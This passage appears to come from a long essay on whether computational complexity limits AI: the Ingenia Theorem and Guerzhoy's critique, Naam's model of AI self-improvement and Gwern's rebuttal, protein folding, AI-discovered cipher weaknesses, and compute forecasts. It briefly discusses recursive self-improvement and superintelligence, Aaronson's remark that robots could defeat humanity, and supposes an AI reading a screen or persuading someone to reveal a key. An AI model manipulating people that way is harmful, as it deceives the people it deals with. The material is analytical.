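In the perfect case, a good enough program exists, so each run must find one with probability at least δ(n). In the chance case, no program within the size limit can pass the test except by luck. If δ(n) and ε(n) were both 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail would be about 0.7%. Testing each program on 250,000 new examples would distinguish a score of 51% from one of 50% almost without error. The numbers of runs and examples needed grow only polynomially with n, so the procedure is fast if her method is. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

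### What the theorem assumes

Van Rooij and colleagues' result is conditional, although they write that no tractable method "exists or can exist". Hirahara's reduction and the procedure above both make random choices, so the theorem has to assume that randomised programs cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but most theorists expect both to be true.

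The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) does not affect the theorem, because Hirahara's proof does not use ETH and the new 3-SAT algorithms still take more than polynomial time. It does matter for van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion that scaling up to human-level situations would take an "astronomical" amount of resources, because NP-hardness alone does not imply exponential growth, and ETH was the usual basis for claiming such growth.

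In Hirahara's perfect case, y is the parity of some of the bits of x. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination easily finds a parity that fits the data, and that the hard part is deciding whether a shorter program would do the same job. Writing down a parity on n bits takes only about n bits, to mark which ones count, so the problem can be hard only when the size limit K is smaller than that. With situations of 1,000 bits, Dr. Ingenia's whole AI would have to fit into about 125 bytes for the problem to be hard, whereas real AI models are usually far larger than their inputs.

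Without the tight size limit, the theorem would need a stronger assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions. If one-way functions exist, pseudorandom functions cannot be learned, however long the program is.

### "Decoys"

Engineers build real AI systems with fast procedures, or with slow ones that they stop early. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if AI-by-Learning is intractable, such procedures cannot have solved it. They conclude that the resulting systems must differ greatly from people, however impressive the systems look, and call them "decoys". They predict that these systems will seem human-like in loose tests but not in stricter ones.

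The paper extends this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, because each must also handle an unlimited range of situations. It also rejects the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly model each part and quickly join them, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

The claim that today's systems fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard is hard to accept. A system fails it only if it does no better than chance, or only negligibly better. Language models predict the next word of human text far more often than chance, and text is a large part of recorded human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues also wrote that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up". Two years later, models were settling famous open problems in mathematics. This counts against the prediction about performance, but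 it doesn't make the models human-like, since a system can be better than people at mathematics and still behave quite differently from them.

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026). They warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds, treating them as theories of the mind, or trying to automate cognitive science. For the first warning they rely on the Ingenia Theorem, and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. The second warning is mostly independent of the theorem. A system that predicts what people do may not explain why they do it, just as tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them.

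The wording of the claim has varied. In a preprint of the article, van Rooij and Guest wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way, though they accepted in a footnote that AI may predict or mimic people on well-defined tasks. The published version says that AI systems cannot "realistically" approximate human behaviour in a reliable and domain-general way. But in *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University news item about the article, van Rooij says that AI systems will not even get close to human-level cognition.

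### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses D for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on Hirahara's parities. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction would disappear.

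The proof works if Dr. Ingenia's method has to succeed on every such distribution, as the paper's appendix requires ("regardless of the distribution"). But then AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, and has no special connection with people.

To show that something must be wrong, Guerzhoy applies the same argument to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He replaces "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", and every step of the proof still holds because none of them uses facts about human behaviour. The proof would then imply that nobody can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet photographs, but a neural network did this well in 2012.

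One could object to the ImageNet example because ImageNet is a single finite collection, while intractability is about what happens as inputs grow. Guerzhoy avoids this problem with the task of telling whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This task is easy to learn for images of any size, but the same substitution would "prove" it intractable.

### One instance of a hard problem

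Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete. A formula with a million variables and two literals in every clause is an instance of SAT, but it is also an instance of 2-SAT, so a program can solve it quickly. To show that a particular formula is hard, we would have to examine that formula.

In AI-by-Learning, the distribution D is part of the input, as the formula is in SAT. Human behaviour is therefore one instance of the problem, or one series of instances if we let the situations get longer. The Ingenia Theorem is a worst-case result about all the instances together. Such a result may have little bearing on the instances people care about, as industrial SAT formulas show.

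Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data, free choice of method and a very low target. Guerzhoy replies that they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on distributions that have nothing to do with people. Nobody has shown that the advantages outweigh this added difficulty, so the result is not a lower bound on the real task.

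### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy does not think such a proof is impossible, but he sees large obstacles. A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical definition of "human-like". In the formal problem, B_s can be any set that excludes at least one behaviour. Real human behaviour is much more regular. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. A reduction would have to encode every instance of some hard problem in behaviour with these regularities.

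Some parts of human behaviour may be hard enough to learn to support the claim. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. Someone could therefore work through a cryptographic function by hand, and no efficient method could learn to predict the results from the inputs alone. Guerzhoy answers that people doing this would write down intermediate steps. Including those steps in the training data may make learning much easier, as it does for parities, and leaving them out makes the task artificial. Nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, so an AI's failure to do so doesn't show that it falls short of human level.

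He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use known procedures or close variations on them. If the training data contain Python code for those procedures, a learner could probably pick them up.

### Inductive bias

A finite set of examples always fits many different rules, so every learning method must prefer some rules to others. Machine learning researchers call this preference the method's inductive bias. Gaussian elimination, for example, works only if the rule is a parity, so it is useless for recognising photographs. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, detect the same small patterns in every part of an image. This suits photographs, where an edge or an eye can appear anywhere, but would not help with parities.

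The no free lunch theorems make this trade-off precise. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other, but for any particular computable function, some method does well. The Ingenia Theorem covers methods with every kind of bias, but it requires a single method to work for every distribution, whereas Dr. Ingenia needs only a method whose bias suits people.

Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody may ever find such a bias. But a proof that human-level AI is unlearnable would have to show that no such bias exists. That would require facts about human behaviour, which the existing proof does not use.

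### The authors' response

Guerzhoy's paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof. In an article from the same year, van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as established and do not discuss his objection.

The closest thing to an answer that Guerzhoy reports is that D is not completely arbitrary, because a program must be able to sample it in polynomial time. The original paper and a social media post by van Rooij both imply this point. The restriction makes sense if human thinking is an efficient computation, and it ensures that the theorem covers human behaviour. But the theorem also covers distributions of image brightness and of meaningless strings that no person would produce. Belonging to this class does not make a distribution hard to learn, so the objection stands.

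### What remains of the theorem

Without the claim about people, the theorem still holds as a conditional result. It concerns the task of finding a program within a size limit that beats chance, when a perfect program within that limit exists. If randomised programs cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time, then no polynomial-time method can do this reliably for every efficiently sampled distribution and every size limit. Guerzhoy notes that a similar conclusion, that some efficiently computable functions are not learnable, has been well known since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984.

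The theorem does weaken one argument for optimism. Machine learning's success on other tasks doesn't guarantee human-level AI, since no efficient method works on everything. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that calling human-level AI inevitable takes more support than that success, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable.

The proof's failure does not show that human-level AI is easy to learn. If someone wrongly argues that a particular SAT formula is hard because SAT is NP-complete, the formula may still be hard for other reasons. Guerzhoy says he has not shown that human behaviour is learnable.

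*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced human-level language in people, so anyone who believes that no physical process can feasibly do this must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened here. This is a good reply to the broadest claims of intractability, including the claim that Dr. Ingenia would fail whatever method she used. It has less bearing on machine learning, because evolution took billions of years and did not start from recorded examples of human behaviour.

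## The argument that hard problems limit how capable AI can become

Van Rooij and colleagues argued that nobody can feasibly create a human-level AI. Others accept that people might build one but argue that hard problems would stop it from getting far ahead of us. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published as a guest post on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. Hertling (2014) wrote a rebuttal, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, which compares the whole question to multiplying several unknown probabilities.

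Naam believes people can build digital minds, but he thinks the "hard takeoff" that Vernor Vinge described in 1993 is almost certainly wrong. In that scenario, an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still, with each generation taking less time than the last. Naam argues that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Chemists, for instance, have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they did in the 1950s, but they still struggle to model molecules.

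### Naam's arithmetic

The fastest approximate methods in chemistry take time proportional to N² for a system of size N. Naam supposes, by analogy, that designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work.

Suppose the human team has intelligence 1 and builds an AI of intelligence 2, which takes 2² = 4 units of work. The AI works twice as fast, so in the same time it does 8 units, enough to build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% smarter. In the same time again, the successor does 4 × 2.83 = 11.3 units and builds an AI of intelligence 3.36, which is 19% smarter. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence never passes 4, twice that of the first AI, because an AI at that level does 16 units of work and can only build an AI as intelligent as itself.

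Naam was more pessimistic in his original post, which Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He wrote that the first AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Doubling the work multiplies the result by √2. Naam applied this factor to the human team's own level of 1, giving 1.41, then divided by the AI's level of 2 to get about 0.71. He should have applied it to 2, the intelligence of the AI the team had already built. Gwern also points out that an AI could copy itself, which gives 100%. Naam corrected the figures in his updated post.

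### How much depends on the assumptions

If the work required is I^k for some other exponent k, an AI of intelligence I builds a successor of intelligence 2 × I^(1/k). For k above 1, the intelligence of successive AIs levels off at 2^(k/(k−1)).

| Exponent k | Intelligence of the first AI's successor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | none |
| 1.1 | 3.76 | 2,048 |
| 1.5 | 3.17 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
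| 3 | 2.52 | 2.83 |

Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of designing an AI grows linearly, or very nearly so, with its intelligence. However, an exponent of 1.5 still allows an AI eight times as intelligent as the entire team that built the first one, and an exponent of 1.1 allows one 2,048 times as intelligent. Nobody knows the exponent, or whether a single number can measure intelligence.

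The ceiling also depends on resources staying fixed. In a follow-up post, Naam acknowledged that the model leaves out general improvements in hardware. Suppose building an AI of intelligence I takes I² units of work, but each AI has twice as much hardware as the one before. The first AI then does 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 units of work and builds an AI of intelligence 4. The second AI has four times the original hardware, so it does 64 units of work and builds an AI of intelligence 8. Intelligence doubles with each generation as long as the hardware does too.

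In the model, each AI also starts its design from scratch. If an AI can build on the work already done, it only has to do the additional work needed for the improvement. The first AI's 8 units then add to the team's 4, which gives an intelligence of √12, or about 3.46. The next two generations reach about 5.1 and 6.8, and the gain per generation approaches 2, with no ceiling. The philosopher Toby Ord describes how a quantity grows when its growth rate is proportional to some power of its current size. A power of 0 gives a straight line, a power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any power above 1 makes the quantity infinite in a finite time. If the work required is proportional to I² and work accumulates, the power is 0. Naam is therefore right that there is no explosion, but progress doesn't stop either.

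There is good evidence that returns diminish in some areas. Naam gives the example of Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used some of those processors to help design the next ones. Performance still took about the same time to double. A post from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially.

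### Gwern's reconstruction

Naam's model is about how fast AI could improve itself. Gwern reconstructs a broader argument, that complexity would keep the effects of any AI small. It has five premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
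4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that each AI would have only small long-term effects, and a further step extends this conclusion to all AIs together. Gwern considers the logic valid but finds every premise questionable or false.

The first two premises rest on confusing a general problem with the instances people need to solve, and exact, worst-case answers with useful ones. The earlier examples of the travelling salesman problem and industrial SAT show how much these distinctions matter. Gwern also cites a 2012 planning program that translated a satellite scheduling task into a SAT formula with about 20 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds.

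Gwern disputes the third premise by arguing that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two agents' running times can grow at the same rate even if one agent has far better code and hardware. With a thousand times as much computing power, an n² method can handle inputs about 32 times as large and an n³ method can handle inputs ten times as large, but a 2ⁿ method can handle inputs with only about ten more items. Gwern's reply is therefore strong for problems with polynomial methods but weak for any that really need exponential time.

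The fourth premise fails in competitive settings, where a small advantage can decide the result. Chess ratings are defined so that a player 100 points ahead should score about 64%. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with 3358 for Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Under the rating formula, Komodo would score 94% against Carlsen. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. So programs went from losing to the best players to beating them almost every time while their ratings rose in a straight line, the pattern that looks like evidence for Naam.

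Small advantages also accumulate, which undermines the fifth premise. An investor who earns an extra 1% a year ends up about 64% richer after 50 years. Producing a champion Go player takes millions of children who try the game and at least 15 years of training, but anyone with the hardware can copy a champion program. Billions of AIs could change society even if they were no better than people at any single task.

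Gwern's argument shows that complexity theory alone does not rule out large effects from AI. Whether the effects will be large depends on which tasks matter and how much extra ability improves results on each one.

### The same limits apply to people

Computers beat people at chess and Go, even though both games are computationally hard when generalised to boards of any size. Hardness of this kind did not protect human players, but some people have hoped that hard problems would leave a permanent role for human experts. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who wrote that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear running out of work, and who then mentioned chess and Go as games where computers win.

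Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, explains that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains as well. He writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. Similarly, it may be infeasible for any machine to work out who wins from an arbitrary position on a large Go board, but a program only has to play better than its opponent to win.

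In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson calls it a common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP means computers can never replace human mathematicians. In his view, P ≠ NP suggests only that machines that overtake us will still lack a general method for automating mathematical discovery, as we do today. In 2026, AI models settled many famous problems but failed on most of those they tried, which fits this view well.

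### Protein folding

Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, has since become a good test of the argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Naam listed protein folding among the problems that remained hard despite decades of faster computers, and wrote in his follow-up that some important cases are exponentially difficult. If each of 100 links in a chain could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes.

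Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that a simplified version of the protein-folding problem is NP-hard. In this version, each amino acid either repels water or does not, and the chain must follow the lines of a cubic grid. The task is to find the shape with the most contacts between water-repelling amino acids.

The theorem covers every possible chain, but living things use only a tiny fraction of them. Evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably, since a protein that needed exponential time to find its shape would be useless to a cell. The same reasoning applies to materials that reach their ground state by cooling.

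In 2020 Google DeepMind entered a neural network called AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest where teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100. The score is based on the share of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and researchers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. On the hardest proteins, which resembled no known structure, its median score was 87. Until 2016, the best teams had scored about 40 or less on such proteins.

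AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, rather than searching through all the possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. For each new protein, it also looked up related proteins from other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. If one becomes bulkier, its neighbour may have to become smaller for the protein to keep working. By comparing many related proteins, a program can find pairs that probably touch, even if they are far apart on the chain. AlphaFold 2's developers reported that its accuracy dropped substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available.

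Several related tasks are harder than predicting a single structure. Some proteins switch between shapes, and some stretches have no fixed shape. When DeepMind predicted the structures of nearly all human proteins in 2021, AlphaFold 2's confidence scores were high for the positions of only 58% of the amino acids. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also model proteins together with DNA and drug molecules, but it still mostly predicts static structures. Its developers reported that it predicts a closed shape for certain proteins even when no other molecule is attached and the actual shape is open. Predicting the steps by which a chain folds is a separate problem.

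Naam was right that simulating molecules exactly takes too much computing. But the difficulty of exact simulation was a poor guide to how soon a program would predict protein structures, because AlphaFold 2 used information that an exact simulation ignores. Its success does not show whether a similar shortcut exists for designing better AI.

### Where hardness still matters

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that hard problems limit any intelligence. It contends that "intelligence" has no meaning precise enough to prove theorems about, whereas computational hardness does. On this view, a superintelligence would face the same intractable problems as everyone else, rather than having the godlike powers of calculation people imagine. We could even use such problems, as cryptographers do, to build barriers that no AI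 could cross.

Everyday tasks that resemble NP-hard problems, such as packing a suitcase, scheduling a meeting or seating wedding guests, are usually small. With thirty items to choose from, a suitcase has about a billion possible combinations, and a computer can check them all quickly. A faster method keeps a table of the most valuable selection found so far for each total weight, and updates it once for each item. With a limit of 20 kilograms, measured in grams, this takes about 600,000 steps. An AI can call a program that does this, and most travellers are happy with a good selection even if it isn't the best.

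Aaronson makes a better case for taking hardness seriously. In his 2017 survey, he argues that hard problems seem rarer than they are because we don't attempt searches we know are hopeless. In his answers to the poll, he adds that asking for the best possible solution often leads to hard instances, even when good solutions are easy to find. For example, the tour of South Korean bars was far easier to find than to prove optimal.

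An AI might therefore be unable to find perfect plans or predict precisely how the world will respond to its actions. These limits are a reason not to treat a superintelligence as all-powerful, but they would not stop it from planning much better than people do.

### Why ciphers are the best case

Cryptographers design ciphers to defeat the tactics that make other hard problems manageable. A program chooses the key at random, so an attacker faces a typical instance and cannot count on a helpful pattern. Approximation doesn't help, because in a good cipher a nearly correct key is as useless as a wrong one. Faster hardware makes little difference. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a billion billion of them per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all.

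NP-hardness alone does not guarantee that typical keys are safe. But for some problems used in cryptography, typical instances are provably as hard as the worst ones. One example is elliptic curve cryptography, which protects much of the Internet. It uses a rule for adding points on a curve and a public starting point P. A user picks a secret number k, adds up k copies of P and publishes the result, Q. With repeated doubling, this takes a few hundred steps for a 256-bit number. The best published general method for recovering k from Q takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer.

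Suppose an attacker had a fast program that found k for only 1% of the possible values of Q. The attacker could pick a random number r, add r copies of P to Q, and give the program the new point, whose secret number is k + r. The new point is equally likely to be any point, so the program has a 1% chance of success. After a few hundred attempts with different values of r, it will almost certainly have succeeded at least once, and subtracting r gives k. On any given curve, then, either nearly all the secrets are hard to find or none are, though the proof does not show which.

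Attackers can also avoid the mathematics. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has used, including intercepting computers in the post, tapping the cables between data centres and stealing keys. An AI that could not break a cipher might still read the message on someone's screen or persuade them to reveal it.

### AI attacks on ciphers in 2026

The first major results came in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, which had already found programming errors in widely used cryptographic software, had now found flaws in the algorithms themselves. One was in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that the US standards agency NIST was evaluating because quantum computers should not be able to break it. HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

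*AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry. The symmetry reduced the work of breaking the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Recovering a key took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). A larger version, HAWK-512, remained impractical to break, but the work required fell from a target of 2¹²⁸ operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, according to the cryptographer JP Aumasson in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026). HAWK's designers later withdrew it from NIST's process.

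The same model made much less progress against AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles data in ten rounds. The model made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still impractical. Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result.

A cryptographic scheme can also fail when the hard problem behind it is sound. In August 2026, Naskrecki used AI agents to find failures in eight published schemes (*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*). One was a commitment scheme, the digital version of sealing a message in an envelope so that the sender cannot change it later. With this scheme, the sender could claim that the envelope contained any message. In each case the fault lay in how the designers had used the hard problem, not in the problem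 itself.

Four papers from Anthropic in late November examined the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, but that doing so would take far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

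More serious news followed two days later, when US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some ciphers already in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from the wording of the advice that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a New York Times report that the weakness is indeed in elliptic curve cryptography, and that Anthropic had known of it since at least October.

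In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that unreleased models at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards.

These events count against Pebblebed's claim that complexity theory is such a strong foundation for cryptography that serious people mostly do not worry about AI defeating it. Nobody has proved that elliptic curve problems are hard. Cryptographers believed they were because decades of attempts to solve them had failed, but AI found something that researchers had missed. No AI could solve a problem that really is hard on average, but nobody can prove that a given cipher depends on one. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the new standards and aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The security of those standards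 also depends on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

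## What complexity can say about when human-level AI arrives

Even if hard problems do not keep AI below human level, they could delay it. Someone has to find a suitable program, and the search might need more computing than people will have for centuries. Complexity theory alone cannot settle this, because the date depends on how much computing this particular search needs, and the theory describes how the computing needed grows with the size of a problem.

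### One target, not a family of inputs

Complexity classes apply to problems with inputs of every size, but human-level AI is a single target with a fixed difficulty, more like one SAT formula than the general SAT problem. Complexity theory formally counts any single instance as easy because some program prints its answer, even if nobody knows which program. So a proof that designing AI is NP-hard would not settle whether human-level AI costs a million dollars or more than the whole world could pay. Neither would a proof that it is in P, since a polynomial can be enormous. The Ingenia Theorem has the same limitation, whatever its other problems, because it also concerns inputs that keep growing.

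*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to state the question in terms of complexity theory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly the same as human-level AI. The post ranked programs by a numerical measure of intelligence, treated AI design as a search for the highest-scoring program of a given length, and conjectured that the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with that length. One reason was the amount of computation needed for Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning that considers every program that could have produced the data. If each program may run for T steps, this takes about T × 2^T steps, or about 10^32 when T is 100.

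One commenter objected that complexity theory is a bad analogy for reaching a fixed level of intelligence, and that engineers need any program that works, not the shortest one. Another pointed out that an NP-complete problem can be easy in all but extremely large cases. The author agreed that designing AGI might have exponential complexity even if human-level AI is feasible with the resources people have, but thought the argument still mattered for judging which futures are likely.

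*10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 post, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. That is a little too strong, because cryptographers choose key lengths using estimates of how the computation needed for an attack grows. But they know roughly how much computation the best published attack needs at each length, and nobody has a comparable figure for designing an AI. Forecasters have had to look for one elsewhere, and most have started from the brain.

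### What the brain shows

The human brain proves that a physical system of modest size, using about 20 watts, can think at human level. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. The Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, has a similar peak speed, but its memory is far too small to hold one number for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

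The amount of computation needed to run a program is a poor guide to the amount needed to find it. A laptop with the right key can decrypt a message instantly, but finding the key may be infeasible. The roboticist Hans Moravec overlooked this difference in 1988, as Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but nobody knew how to write a program that would give them human-level intelligence.

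### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also tried to estimate how much computation the search would take. She forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with enough economic impact to raise world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She compared the computation needed to train it with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. She assumed the methods of 2020 for all her figures.

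The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. A brain that does 10^15 operations per second does about 10^24 in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra put her central estimate a thousand times higher because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading.

Three of her hypotheses extrapolate from existing neural networks to a model that does about 10^16 operations per second and has about 3 × 10^14 weights. She used past trends to estimate how many training examples a model of that size requires. She was most uncertain about how long each example has to last. Feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to plan a career. With 10^13 examples of 100 seconds each, training takes 10^16 × 10^13 × 100 = 10^31 operations. If each example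 lasts a billion seconds, it takes 10^38.

The genome hypothesis also assumes long examples, but supposes that the model needs only about 750 million weights, roughly the number of bytes in the human genome.

The highest anchor is evolution. Cotra assumed that over the past billion years or so, about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, doing about 10^4 operations per second. That gives 10^25 operations per second for about 10^16 seconds, or about 10^41 operations in total.

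| Hypothesis | Central estimate of training operations | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short examples | about 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | between 10^31 and 10^38 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium examples | between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Neural network, long examples | about 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | no estimate | 10% |

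A complexity barrier would appear in the last row. Cotra's example is a training landscape with so many bad local minima that no available method reaches a transformative model. She thought this unlikely, partly because evolution wasted so much computation. Its populations were larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. She also noted that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about as much computation to train as all animal brains perform in a fraction of a second.

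Cotra combined these estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Was evolution lucky?

The evolution anchor works as an upper limit only if evolution would usually succeed when given that much computation. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the algorithms for reasoning cannot be too complicated, since evolution found them. A commenter replied that this shows only that finding them is possible, not that it is easy.

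*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes a hypothetical world of "Hard Intelligence", where only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level minds. Even in that world, everyone who wondered how easily intelligence evolves would live on a planet where it had evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, our own existence can't simply count as evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

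If evolution needed that much luck, a computer would have to simulate a vast number of planets. Even for Earth alone, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the whole evolutionary history of nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. That is about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total, a range that includes Cotra's figure. They thought a better-designed search could reduce this by 5, 10 or even 25 factors of ten, but could not say which.

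How much luck we should suspect depends on a philosophical dispute. Suppose a fair coin decides whether 10 people or 1,000 people come into existence, and you find that you exist. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should consider the larger group 100 times as likely as the smaller one, because it contains 100 times as many people who could be you. The same reasoning multiplies the odds that intelligence arises easily rather than with difficulty by about 10^1000, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence. But if there was any chance to begin with that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, the assumption makes this certain. Many people take that as a reason to reject the assumption.

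The main alternative, the Self-Sampling Assumption, is to reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. Your existence is then no evidence about the coin, so you have to rely on other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently, and crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. The selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became intelligent, so these other cases are evidence that the path from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain was probably not very hard. The evolution of nervous systems themselves may still have needed luck, and so may the final stage from capable brains to human-level intelligence.

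The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth gives further evidence. Suppose intelligence requires several hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing n steps within time t is then proportional to t^n. Intelligence took about 80% of Earth's habitable period to evolve, with roughly a billion years left. If there were seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8^7) of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it this early. With 100 steps, only about two in ten billion would have.

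This evidence counts strongly against a long series of lucky steps, but one extremely unlikely step would fit the timing well. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one such step probably occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The LessWrong post on AGI design assumed exactly one, the chance appearance of a "hard" mental module in a chimp-like ancestor, and concluded that people could build a superhuman intelligence only by copying that module from the brain. Machine learning has since produced models that settle famous mathematical problems, without anyone reverse engineering a brain. If a hard step exists, it must concern some ability those models still lack.

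### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first gives a neat graph, and he thinks forecasters who lack the other two rely on it because it is easy to measure, even though it can't determine the date by itself.

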